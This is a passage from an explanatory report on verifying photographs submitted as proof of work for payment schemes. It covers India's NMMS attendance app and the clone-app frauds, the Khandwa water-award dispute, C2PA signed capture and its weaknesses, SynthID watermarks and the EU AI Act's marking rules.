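A close shot can show whether mortar fills the joints, but it might come from any wall. A wide shot shows which wall it is but not the joints, and a few overlapping pictures, moving in from the wide shot to the close one, connect the two. Scale matters most for holes and trenches, because a photograph taken from low down can make a shallow pit look deep. A marked rod standing on the bottom shows the depth, as long as the rod is real and the reviewer can see where it rests. The contractor has to photograph reinforcing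 steel before the pour, because the concrete will cover it.

Staging is less likely to succeed if the engineer chooses the views on the day. Suppose the contractor has finished only three of the eight views, and the engineer picks two at random and asks for new pictures within the hour. The chance that both are finished is 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%. If the engineer picks three, it is under 2%. An engineer who asks for the same two every month loses this advantage, because the contractor will finish those two.

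This arithmetic does not apply to a contractor who is willing to fabricate. Truepic estimates that an hour is enough to generate six pictures. A five-minute deadline would be harder to meet, but honest contractors with a weak signal would also miss it. An instruction given on the day therefore works well for catching old photographs and half-built walls, but only modestly for catching generated photographs.

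Live video is harder to fake because the verifier can react to what appears. The engineer can ask the site foreman to start at the road, walk round the back without switching off the camera, push hard against a wall and scrape the mortar with a key. A wall of loose blocks would move. A video made in advance can't show the foreman doing something its maker did not foresee. Software that altered the camera's picture fast enough might be able to fake this, so a convincing call is good evidence but not proof. The bigger problems are that a call takes the verifier's time at every site, and that many of the places that are hardest to visit also have the worst connections.

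Some companies, including Truepic, offer apps that take the picture themselves and sign it immediately. India had already tried a simpler version on a very large scale, with an official app that stamped each picture with a time and place.

### India's attendance app

India's rural employment scheme, known until 2026 as MGNREGS, guaranteed 100 days of paid manual work a year to any rural household that asked for it. Workers dug ponds, built tracks and planted trees. The government has long worried about paying for work that nobody did. Kumar (2011), in *Photo evidence mandatory for all NREGA work*, reported that the rural development ministry had told states to photograph the works and put the pictures online. An official said most of the reported irregularities involved people who were paid for little or no work.

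The Ministry of Rural Development introduced an attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), in 2021. The worksite supervisor, called a mate, uses it to photograph the workers at the start and end of each day. The app stamps each picture with the time and location. The mate can take pictures offline but needs a connection to upload them. The ministry told parliament that from 1 January 2023 the two-photograph rule covered all works except those for an individual household's benefit.

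On 8 July 2025 the ministry wrote to the states about widespread misuse. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the seven kinds that the ministry had found:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- old photographs in place of live ones
- a different number of workers in the picture than on the attendance list
- a different mix of men and women than on the list
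- the same photograph on several attendance lists
- different people in the morning and afternoon pictures
- no afternoon picture at all

A mate who photographs an old picture on another phone, a trick called recapture, gets a new file with today's date and the worksite's location. Down To Earth also reported that the app would not record a new day's attendance if the previous afternoon's picture was missing, so users got round this by deleting the app and reinstalling it.

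No generated images appear on the ministry's list, and none were needed, because the app checked when and where somebody took a picture but not what was in it. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that works on the delivery of public services, wrote in The Wire that the app would accept a photo of a tree or a blank wall.

### Four levels of checking

The ministry responded with a plan for people to check the pictures. Village councils would check all of them every day. Officials in the block, an area of many villages, would recheck 20%, district officials 10% and state officials 5%. Each level would use its existing staff. The councils would keep the pictures for a year or until a social audit, in which villagers examine the scheme's records.

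The four levels of checking give less protection than they seem to. The village council looks at everything, but it also helps to run the works, so it is the level most likely to know about a fraud already. If the other three choose their samples at random and independently, the chance that none of them sees a given false picture is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%. An outside official would almost certainly see at least one picture from a long-running fraud with hundreds of false ones, but might not recognise the fraud, because several of the seven kinds of misuse are invisible in a single picture. For example, an official would have to compare attendance lists to notice that the same photograph supports three of them.

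The ministry also tied wages to the pictures. Workers earned a full day's pay for two photographs, half for one, and nothing if there were none. Buddha pointed out that the scheme pays by the task, so a crew could finish its work and still lose half its pay because an upload failed. If a mate with forty workers loses the signal one afternoon, the crew loses twenty days' wages in total. The ministry had exempted small worksites with poor connections but had since withdrawn the exemption. Workers could check their pictures online for only 15 days, and many had no smartphone. In the Nallamala forest, home of the Chenchu people, Buddha had heard that officials had stopped offering work altogether because they feared liability for wages when the app failed.

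Buddha is a critic of the app and was writing an opinion piece, but the rule does create an awkward incentive. A mate whose app crashed at four o'clock could protect forty honest workers by photographing that morning's picture. The ministry would count this as manipulation, so its list mixes theft with attempts to get round a faulty system, and a count of irregular pictures would overstate the number of false claims. *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands NMMS App be revoked, social audits be strengthened* (Mainstream Weekly, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a coalition of workers' groups asked the government to drop the app and rely more on social audits.

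### Face checks and cloned apps

On 1 July 2026, India replaced its rural job scheme with VB-G RAM G, which raised the guarantee to 125 days of work. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), supervisors now record attendance by face authentication, in which software matches each worker's face to a stored record. The rules allow exceptions for poor connections and faulty devices. Aruna's *Tribal Stage Padayatra Against Face App for VB-G Ram G* (2026) reports that on the day the scheme began, tribal workers in Andhra Pradesh marched against the face app because of weak signals.

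Within two months of the introduction of face authentication, which should make it harder to list absent workers, officials were investigating a suspected fraud larger than any reported under the old rules. At a meeting on 21 August, the ministry and the state of Rajasthan discussed about 256,000 cases of duplicate photographs in workers' face checks, some 205,000 of them from one district, Jaisalmer. Three places account for nearly two thirds of the district's total, according to figures in Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). This concentration looks more like an organised operation than scattered mates with bad signals.

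Five teams went to the villages. In most areas they found no workers and no sign that anyone had done the work, although wages had gone straight into bank accounts. Hemant Swaroop Mathur, the state official in charge, said investigators suspected a cloned app, which copied the official one but let users enter data without its checks. Somebody had also apparently marked attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite where the official app is supposed to work. Officials had rejected a significant number of the entries. Mathur said firm conclusions would have to wait for the full inspection report.

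If the suspicion is right, the weak point was the server that received the data. A face check on the phone doesn't prevent fraud if the server also accepts entries from a program that skips the check. Signed capture is one way to address this. The fraudsters reportedly uploaded old photographs repeatedly and were caught because of the duplicates. Someone who used an image generator to give each face a new background and expression every day would leave no exact duplicates to find.

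Similar allegations followed in Uttar Pradesh. In October, The New Indian Express's *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026) described a media report that a clone app was marking attendance in bulk from photographs stored on phones. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, shared the report and blamed the governing BJP. Ten days later, the rural development minister launched a more secure version of the app, according to India Education Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026) reported that the system would move to AI-based verification.

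On 4 November Ramesh said that clone apps had been used to fake attendance in a second district, Sant Kabir Nagar, after an earlier case in Gorakhpur. Webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026) reported the accusation. The accusation does not make clear whether the fake entries came before or after the new version, and Ramesh acknowledged that the government had issued a clarification about Gorakhpur. A politician's post is weak evidence about the two districts. The Jaisalmer inspections are much stronger evidence because they had teams on the ground.

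### Khandwa: 129,046 works and 21 images

Photographs can also support a claim to a prize. In November 2025 the district of Khandwa in Madhya Pradesh won first place and 20 million rupees in a national water conservation campaign. The campaign encouraged cheap structures such as recharge pits, which let rain soak into the ground, and Khandwa reported 129,046 works, more than any other district.

In late December the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar reported that images from Khandwa carried the watermarks of AI tools. Jitu Patwari, the Congress party's leader in the state, accused officials of winning the award with AI images that turned two-foot-deep pits into wells. He said visitors to the sites had found fields and empty ground. The AIDEM's *National Water Award Under Cloud* (2025), a critical account, adds that local reporters said the structures existed only on paper, and that opposition leaders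 claimed satellite maps showed ponds on land farmers were cultivating.

The administration rejected all of this. According to ThePrint's *MP*, a PTI news agency story, the chief executive of the district council, Nagarjun Gowda, said the critics had confused two websites. He said the award depended on photographs in the campaign's own system, where the national water ministry had checked every image and inspected a random 1% of the works. The district had found 21 AI images on Catch the Rain, a separate site for education and publicity. Gowda said someone may have uploaded them with malicious intent and the district was taking action. Particle News' *Khandwa Serves Notices Over AI Images as Officials Defend National Water Award* reported notices to about 20 teachers.

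Gowda gave a somewhat different explanation in ThePrint's *Madhya Pradesh IAS officers deny using AI-generated images*, saying that Catch the Rain contained many images "used for representational purposes". Illustrations on a publicity site would be harmless, unlike malicious uploads. The site might contain both, but the two explanations don't fit together well.

The water ministry, which gave the award, supported the district. News On AIR's *Jal Shakti Ministry rejects social media allegations claiming misuse of images* (2025) reported the ministry's statement that officials physically verify at least 1% of works and check the rest from a desk, using coordinates, photographs and spending records. IANS's *PIB Fact Check dismisses claims of AI-generated images in National Water Awards* reported that the government's own fact-checking unit called the allegations "fake".

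If the 21 images were on the publicity site, as officials say, they are no evidence about the award. But that would not settle whether many of the pits and ponds are missing, as claimed. Inspections could settle this, since 1% of the works is about 1,290 sites, enough to reveal large-scale fabrication if the inspectors chose them at random and gave no warning. In their statements, officials give the share of works inspected but not how many failed.

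The desk checks are weaker support. At one minute per photograph, one person would need about a year of full-time work to check the other 127,000 or so, and a minute is not long enough to tell a two-foot pit from a deep one unless something in the picture shows the scale. A marked rod in each photograph might have prevented disputes like the allegation about pits and wells.

Outsiders could not examine the award photographs. Gowda said that the district had submitted its evidence through a portal that only its top official can open, and that the journalists had looked at a separate public one. By 30 December, according to The AIDEM, no independent inquiry had confirmed the allegations or cleared the officials. By then, social media users were making similar claims about Varanasi, a district that had also won 20 million rupees, and Gowda blamed the same confusion between websites. If the ministry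 published the award photographs with their coordinates, local people could go and look for the pits.

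## Signed capture and content provenance

The time and place stored in a photograph's file are ordinary text, so Truepic could change them with free apps. *Signed capture* makes such changes detectable. The recording device attaches a cryptographic signature when it records, and the signature stops matching if anyone later edits the file. The signature becomes part of the file's *provenance*, the record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since.

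### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that software computes from every byte of a file. A SHA-256 hash, the common type, is always 64 characters long, whether the file is a delivery note or an hour of video. If a contractor darkens one pixel in a photograph of a wall, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't stop a forger, who can edit the picture and compute a new hash.

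A digital signature stops that with a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn the photograph's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one that passes.

A forger could still invent a pair of keys and label them as a well-known camera's. To prevent this, a company called a certification authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a particular product. The authority has its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at an authority that the verifier's software already trusts. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it if the key turns out to be unsafe.

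### From the shutter to the ministry

Most signing cameras follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The public name of the standard is Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), came out in January, and version 2.4 had followed by August. When a contractor photographs a wall with a C2PA phone, the file goes through these steps:

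1. The phone records the scene and turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture.
2. The camera app writes *assertions*, which C2PA defines as labelled statements about when, where and how somebody made or changed the file. One assertion is compulsory. It states whether the app created the file or opened an existing one.
3. The app computes a hash of the picture and packs it with the assertions into a *manifest*, which normally travels inside the image file.
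4. The phone signs the manifest with its private key and attaches the certificate.
5. A time-stamping authority, an outside service with its own certificate, adds a signed statement of the time.
6. If somebody crops or retouches the picture in compatible software, the software adds a new manifest that describes the edit and keeps the old one.
7. The verifier's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and the time stamp, and looks up the certification authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

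The time stamp in step 5 shows that the signature already existed, so it sets only a latest possible time for the signing. A phone that was offline when it signed in March might get its stamp only in May. The verifier can set an earliest time by withholding an instruction from the claimant until the day.

Any company can write software that produces manifests, so in 2025 C2PA also opened a conformance programme, and it publishes a list of the products that qualify. Applicants must describe how their product makes and stores its keys and how it resists abuse, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. The programme launched with two assurance levels, the higher one with stronger hardware protection, and C2PA explains that each certificate records the product's level. However, Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance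 Program* (2025), a summary of a talk about the launch, reports that participants in the first phase simply assert that they meet the requirements.

In *device attestation*, a security chip in the phone signs a report on the phone's condition, such as whether it started up with its original software and how recent its security updates are. The server that issues certificates can refuse a phone that fails this check.

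### Which devices sign in late 2026

| Device | What it signs | Limits for a payment scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 phones | Every photograph from the Pixel Camera app, in C2PA format | Depends on sound, up-to-date phone software |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographs in an optional mode, Reference Image, in Apple's own format | From $1,199; at launch, unavailable in China and no capture in the EU |
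| Canon EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Photographs, in C2PA format | Aimed at news organisations |
| Some Sony Alpha and Cinema Line cameras | Still photographs only, in C2PA format | Licence needed |

Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel's app holds the higher assurance level. The app's private key is stored in a security chip that makes signatures but doesn't release the key. Canon announced its service as a system for newsrooms and began it in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026 (Canon, 2026). Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has only just opened its own service to individual photographers.

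Most phones sign a picture after their software has processed it. Apple (2026) argues that an attacker who controls the software could swap the picture before it is signed. In the iPhone's optional mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels instead. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Apple's servers later check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls this the most reliable approach so far. His organisation, WITNESS, has built capture tools for human rights work.

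The iPhone also records the earliest and latest times a photograph could have been taken. It fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average, keeps the newest, and requests another after the photograph. If a contractor's phone has no signal from eight in the morning until six in the evening, a photograph taken during that time has a ten-hour window. If the contractor deliberately stays offline from March to May, the window is two months wide, and the ministry should reject the photograph as proof of the wall's state in May.

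### What happens on upload

Credentials are easy to lose. Many websites and messaging services compress pictures and discard the file's extra data, including the manifest, and anyone who wants to hide an edit can remove the manifest with ordinary software. Even an intact manifest can mislead a casual reader. Google Messages began displaying credentials in September 2026, but Sood (2026) points out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app doesn't tell users whether a picture is real, and it has nothing to display for files without credentials.

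C2PA has a partial remedy for files that lose their manifest. The maker stores a copy of the manifest online and puts an invisible watermark in the picture, and software that finds the watermark can fetch the copy. This gives weaker proof than the original file, because compression has changed the bytes and the hash no longer matches. A payment scheme has a simpler option because it controls how files arrive. The ministry can have contractors upload the original file to its website instead of sending pictures through a messaging app.

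### What a valid signature proves

If the ministry's software accepts the signature on a photograph of a finished wall, the ministry knows that a device or app with a certified key signed exactly these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. A trusted time stamp also shows that the signature existed by a certain time. If the phone has not been compromised, the picture came through its camera and not from an image generator.

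The ministry still doesn't know whether the wall is real or a stack of loose blocks, whether it belongs to this school, or whether there is steel in the corners. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in its explainer that credentials do not show whether provenance data is true. Like signed stove readings, signed photographs mainly protect against fabricated evidence, although a narrow time window also helps against old photographs.

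Signing can still help a lot. In the earlier example, when 80% of dishonest contractors could send convincing photographs, 8.6% of the convincing claims were false. If signing reduced the 80% to 20%, because most of those contractors can't or won't stage a wall, the false share would fall to 2.3%. Nobody has measured the real reduction, which depends on how many dishonest contractors find another way to get a false picture signed.

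### Photographing a screen

The easiest way to defeat signed capture is recapture, which means photographing an existing image, as Indian supervisors did with old attendance pictures. If a contractor photographs a generated picture of a finished wall, the camera signs a genuine photograph of a false image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's design within days. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks include a test for recapture.

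A camera that measures distance can help detect a photograph of a screen, because a screen is flat and a building site isn't. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can confirm that a subject was three-dimensional, and the C2PA specification lets a manifest include a depth map. A plastered wall photographed from straight ahead is nearly as flat as a screen, so a scheme that relies on depth should include photographs of corners and views along the wall.

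Another check uses the phone's motion sensors. If the foreman steps sideways while filming, nearby blocks should shift across the picture more than the hill behind them, and the shift should agree with the movement the phone measured. If the phone is filming a still image on a screen, the blocks and the hill move together. A video played on the screen would have to match the foreman's steps, which is harder to arrange.

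Software can also look for traces of a screen, such as reflections, a visible edge or fine stripes where its pixels interfere with the camera's. Gregory reports that specialised capture apps have included recapture checks for some time. These checks are estimates, so they produce false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 photographs are recaptures, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine photographs. It flags 90 recaptures and 198 genuine photographs, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. A flag should lead to a request for a second picture from another angle before anyone withholds money.

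### False positions

A signed location can still be false, because the phone estimates its position from satellite signals and nearby networks, and the camera app signs whatever estimate it receives. Software on the phone can supply a false estimate, and radio equipment can imitate the satellite signals. A contractor could photograph last year's school and produce a correctly signed image with the coordinates of this year's site. Estimates are also sometimes wrong without any tampering, particularly in steep valleys or beside tall buildings. Gregory considers it an advantage that Apple's Reference Image doesn't rely on location, which he calls inaccurate and a potential privacy risk.

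The background in photographs taken from fixed viewpoints is better evidence of location than coordinates. Coordinates are still worth recording, because an inspector can use them to find the site.

### Nikon: revoking every certificate

In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera with a software update aimed mainly at news organisations and creators. Within days a user known as Horshack showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. According to Nikon's notice, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, the update came out on 27 August and Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September. Nikon suspended the service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company would revoke every certificate issued until then.

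Announcing the revocation was not enough to stop the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that the suspension blocked only new certificates. Owners who already had a certificate could keep signing if they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service, which would have deleted the certificate. By then somebody had obtained a valid signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Online validation tools still accepted pictures from cameras whose certificates had been revoked, although C2PA's software kit includes code for checking revocation.

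The ministry should confirm that its own software checks for revoked certificates, both when a picture arrives and again before payment. It also needs a plan for honest claimants whose certificates are revoked. A contractor who had signed every photograph with a Z6III would have lost the benefit of all of them through no fault of their own, and could not have retaken them because the wall would by then have been plastered over.

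A signature can be worthless even when the maker's key is safe, because a chip that never releases its key will still sign a false picture if compromised software sends it one. When Google launched signing on the Pixel, it acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system (Google, 2025). *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) demonstrated that a phone camera app at the top assurance level could be made to sign an image it never took. Most contractors would not attempt this themselves, but one person with the skill could sell signed pictures to hundreds of them.

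Apple can respond to a compromise by revoking fraudulent images. It also scores how closely the raw data matches the physical traits of its sensors, and if one camera's pictures drift too far from those traits, Apple can revoke everything that camera produced. The scoring model is secret, so an honest photographer whose picture was revoked this way could not easily challenge the decision.

Apple's privacy protection prevents anyone outside the company from telling whether two reference images came from the same phone. This makes photographers in dangerous countries safer, but it also hides information from payers. A ministry paying for school construction, for example, would want to know if one phone supplied the pictures for thirty schools that are supposed to have thirty different foremen.

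### When claimants own cheap phones

Few contractors in a rural district own any of the devices in the table, and far fewer families with a cookstove do. A scheme has four realistic choices.

| Choice | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated app on the claimant's phone | Signing, recapture checks and a record of which phone took which picture | Old phones may lack the hardware or the updates |
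| Lent device | Known hardware and settings | Cost, and the claimant may have months alone with it |
| Witness signature | A named person who answers for the picture | Friendship, pressure or a bribe |
| No signature at capture | Open to everyone | The verifier has to catch false pictures in other ways |

A dedicated app is usually the first option to consider. Google says other Android developers can use the same attestation tools as its own camera. The scheme's server should require an attestation report with every picture, which would make it much harder to submit pictures from cloned apps like the one suspected in Rajasthan. But requiring recent security updates as well will shut out people whose phones no longer receive them, while accepting phones without those updates will let in some that are easier to compromise.

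Lending a $1,199 iPhone to each of 200 school sites would cost about $240,000, so cheaper phones with a dedicated app make more sense. A ministry could also give twenty phones to district staff to carry from site to site, but the staff would then see each wall themselves, and their reports would be worth more than the signatures on their photos.

A witness signature needs only one suitable phone in the village. Under the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, an extension of C2PA, a named person adds a signature to a picture, separate from the camera's. The head teacher might sign a statement that the photograph shows the new classroom on the day she saw it. Her statement covers the place and the state of the wall, which the camera's signature can't. Its value depends on whether she can safely refuse to sign, which may be difficult if the contractor is the mayor's brother.

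Even if files are unsigned, a scheme can compute a hash of each one on arrival and get a time stamp for it. This needs no equipment from the claimant. The time-stamped hash prevents officials or the contractor from replacing the file later without detection, and it sets the latest time at which the file could have been created. It can't show that the picture was genuine when it arrived.

Requiring signatures would exclude many honest people. Suppose 1,000 contractors claim payment for finished walls and 100 of the claims are false. If 30% of the honest contractors own a signing phone and 10% of the dishonest ones get a false picture signed, 280 claims are signed, and 10 of those are false. Of the 720 unsigned claims, 90 are false. That is 12.5%, only slightly above the 10% rate for all claims. A ministry that refused unsigned claims would turn away 630 honest contractors to stop 90 dishonest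 ones. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data alone can count against a file.

Under a fairer rule, signed claims are paid faster and unsigned claims go through another check, such as a video call. The scheme then has to fund enough of those checks. If unsigned claims take three months to pay and signed ones take a week, the signature is compulsory in practice for anyone with wages to pay.

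### Keeping the proof for decades

A dispute over a forest project or a school's foundations may start twenty years after the photograph was taken. By then the camera's certificate will have expired, and its maker may have closed the service used to check whether the certificate was revoked. Advances in mathematics or computing may also allow someone to forge the old type of signature. They could then make a false picture in 2046 and sign it as though a phone had taken it in 2026.

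A trusted time stamp protects against this, provided the stamp is still secure. If a secure stamp shows that a signature existed in 2026, a forgery method developed in 2040 cannot have produced it. To keep this protection, an archive can add a new stamp with a newer algorithm before the old one weakens. The new stamp should cover the photograph, the original signature, the certificates, proof that nobody had revoked them at the time, and the earlier stamp. For iPhone images, Apple's final signature is built to stay secure for decades, according to Gregory, but the phone deletes the original signed sensor data 30 days after processing unless the user saves it.

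This stopped being a distant concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer US algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

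Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that advises on codes, had urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch immediately. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's list of algorithms to look out for that 256-bit elliptic-curve keys are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. C2PA permits signatures using these keys, larger curves or RSA, an older method that Valsorda thinks might serve for a while. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA, so it might have published the same list without any new attack.

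The joint statement doesn't imply that anyone has forged a signed photograph, or that a building contractor could. Valsorda suspects that any attack is still expensive, whereas a contractor can photograph a screen for free. The statement also doesn't show that the cameras now in use are secure, because it doesn't identify which algorithms are weak. Until the companies or the US government name them, a verifier can only find out which algorithms its cameras, certificates and time stamps rely on, and ask the suppliers when they will change them.

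Stored records are easier to protect than cameras in the field. A carbon registry can add a post-quantum time stamp to its existing files without asking claimants for anything. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. A registry that shares his caution can use two stamps, one post-quantum and one based on large RSA keys, so that the record is still protected if either method fails.

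## Testing whether a photograph or document was generated

Few claimants own a phone that signs its pictures, so the verifier has to judge most photographs from the file itself. The tests that can help differ in how much work they take and how much a positive result establishes. If a contractor's photograph of a finished wall also appears on another builder's website, the verifier can find the copy in seconds and show it to the contractor. A program that rates the same photograph as probably generated gives only a score, which the contractor can't easily contest. It makes sense to look for copies first, then read the metadata, check for a watermark, examine the camera noise, test the light and perspective, and use a trained detector last.

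### Copies and metadata

A reverse image search compares a picture with those a search engine has indexed from the web. The engine reduces each picture to a list of numbers describing its content and returns the pictures with the closest lists. This finds stock photographs and pictures from news sites or builders' brochures. It won't find photographs of last year's school if nobody published them, so the ministry should also search its own archive of past claims.

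An ordinary hash is of little use for that search, because saving a copy at lower quality changes it completely. A *perceptual hash* changes much less. In one common version, the software shrinks the photograph to a grey image nine pixels wide and eight high, and records whether each pixel is darker than the one to its right. That gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 yes-or-no answers. A compressed copy usually differs from the original in a few of them, while two unrelated photographs differ in about half. Mirroring or heavily cropping the picture defeats this simple version, although software can test the mirrored picture too. Legitimate photographs taken every month from the same fixed viewpoint can also match, so the search should concentrate on matches between different projects.

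Neither search catches a picture that somebody generated for a single claim. The metadata might expose it if the forger was careless. Besides the time and place, a photograph's file usually lists the camera model, the exposure and sometimes the last program that saved it. A reviewer might notice a phone that went on sale after the stated date, or an image size that the phone can't produce. Anyone can rewrite these entries. Messaging apps also delete them from genuine pictures, so missing metadata means very little.

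### SynthID and the flooded toilet

Some generators mark their own pictures. Google's image tools add a watermark called SynthID, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but Google's SynthID Detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it is much harder to lose than metadata.

SynthID helped expose a false damage claim in autumn 2026. An Airbnb host in Australia demanded about A$1,700 from a guest and sent a photograph of a toilet overflowing into a flooded room. According to *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (Walker, 2026), the guest posted the photograph on Reddit, where users soon found the SynthID watermark. They also noticed that the picture made no physical sense. Water ran down from the seat without splashing, and inches of it stayed in one room instead of spreading through the house. The bathroom was upstairs, so a real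 flood would have ruined the ceiling below. Airbnb rejected the claim.

The Australian broadcaster ABC then checked what appears to be the same case, as reported in mako's *המארח ב-Airbnb דרש כסף על סתימה באסלה* (2026). The guest was a French tourist who had given the Hobart host a one-star review. SynthID Detector showed that Google's AI tools had made or edited the photograph. ABC also checked two invoices, one for A$1,500 to remove a "foreign object" and one for A$255 for cleaning. Neither company named on the invoices matched a real business. The registration numbers were invalid, emails bounced, and no business of the right kind operated at either address. These checks would have exposed the invoices even if the photograph had carried no watermark.

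Because the wording is "made or edited", a contractor who uses one of Google's AI tools to remove a passer-by from a genuine photograph may also end up with a marked file. In the Hobart case, the impossible water makes an innocent edit hard to believe. But the false picture doesn't settle the whole dispute between the host and the guest. The host also accused the guest of leaving the toilet dirty, and shared messages from another person in the house to support this. The guest denies it.

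The same tool can also detect generated pictures of aid. In March 2026 a Facebook user posted an image of two Philippine politicians handing out food packs from a truck in Davao City. In *Photo of Sara, Paolo Duterte food drive in Davao City is AI-generated*, fact-checkers at VERA Files (2026) found the SynthID watermark across nearly the whole image, as well as a visible Google Gemini logo and illegible text on the boxes. The post still drew more than 11,000 reactions.

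A photograph without a watermark may still be false. SynthID Detector detects only Google's watermark, and a forger can use another company's generator. Some generators are free to download, and a person running one can leave out any watermarking step. Heavy editing, or passing the picture through a second generator, can damage a watermark. Photographs that are staged or presented in the wrong context come from real cameras, so they never had a generator's watermark.

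For example, suppose that 30% of false photographs carry Google's SynthID watermark, and 1% of honest ones do because of harmless edits. An honest photograph is then about 1.4 times (99 ÷ 70) as likely as a false one to lack the mark. If 10% of all the photographs are false, about 7% of the unmarked ones are. Once forgers learn to avoid Google's tools and only 5% of false photographs carry the mark, the ratio falls to about 1.04.

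### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market by then until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

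A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, sets out how to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that under the code no single marking technique is good enough for content that may spread online, so providers should normally use at least two. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, identifies these as digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and says only C2PA fits the code's description of the metadata. Providers may also keep a log or fingerprint of what they generate. According to Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August*, which covers an earlier draft, providers should offer the public a free detector with confidence scores. If they do, a verifier could run each photograph through several companies' detectors instead of only Google's.

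The law leaves gaps that matter for payments. The duty to mark does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing, and the European Commission also exempts short sequences of numbers, which seems to include an invented meter reading. Image generators that people have already downloaded will keep producing unmarked pictures. Users must also disclose deepfakes, which the Commission defines to include realistic false images of existing places and objects. A contractor in the EU who submits an unlabelled generated picture of a school is therefore probably breaking this rule, but a contractor willing to commit fraud is unlikely to add the label.

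### Camera noise and light

If the file carries no mark, an examiner can look for signs that a camera took it. The pixels in a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every picture from that camera. An examiner can average a few dozen other pictures from the same phone until mainly the pattern remains, then test whether the disputed photograph contains it. If a patch lacks the pattern, software may have filled it in. The test could also link pictures from different schools to one phone, which is not possible with the signatures on Apple's reference images.

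Compression and resizing weaken the noise pattern that a phone's camera leaves in its pictures, and so does merging several exposures into each picture, as some phones do. A forger with enough pictures from a phone can copy its pattern into a generated picture. Photographing the generated picture with the phone is easier still, because the phone then adds its own noise.

Light and perspective tests check the geometry of a photograph. The courses of blocks along a straight wall are parallel, so their lines should converge on a single point in the image. Lines drawn from the tips of objects through the tips of their shadows should also meet at a point, because the sun casts all the shadows. If the lines in half the wall converge on a different point from the rest, somebody may have added that half. A skilled retoucher needs some effort to correct such errors, but a good image generator often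 gets the geometry right, and an edit to a real photograph can follow the existing lines.

Shadows can also show that a photograph was not taken when or where claimed. On the equator in late March, the sun is almost overhead at noon, so a 2-metre rod casts almost no shadow. If a photograph supposedly taken there at noon shows the rod casting a 2-metre shadow on level ground, the sun was at 45 degrees and the time was closer to nine in the morning or three in the afternoon. The test doesn't work on a cloudy day, and an old photograph taken at the right hour and season would pass it.

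### Detectors and new generators

A trained detector is a neural network that has learned from many pictures labelled as genuine or generated. It gives each new picture a score, and the verifier chooses the score above which to flag a picture as generated. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of genuine pictures the detector passes and the share of generated pictures it catches. A detector that passes every picture scores 50%, the same as guessing at random.

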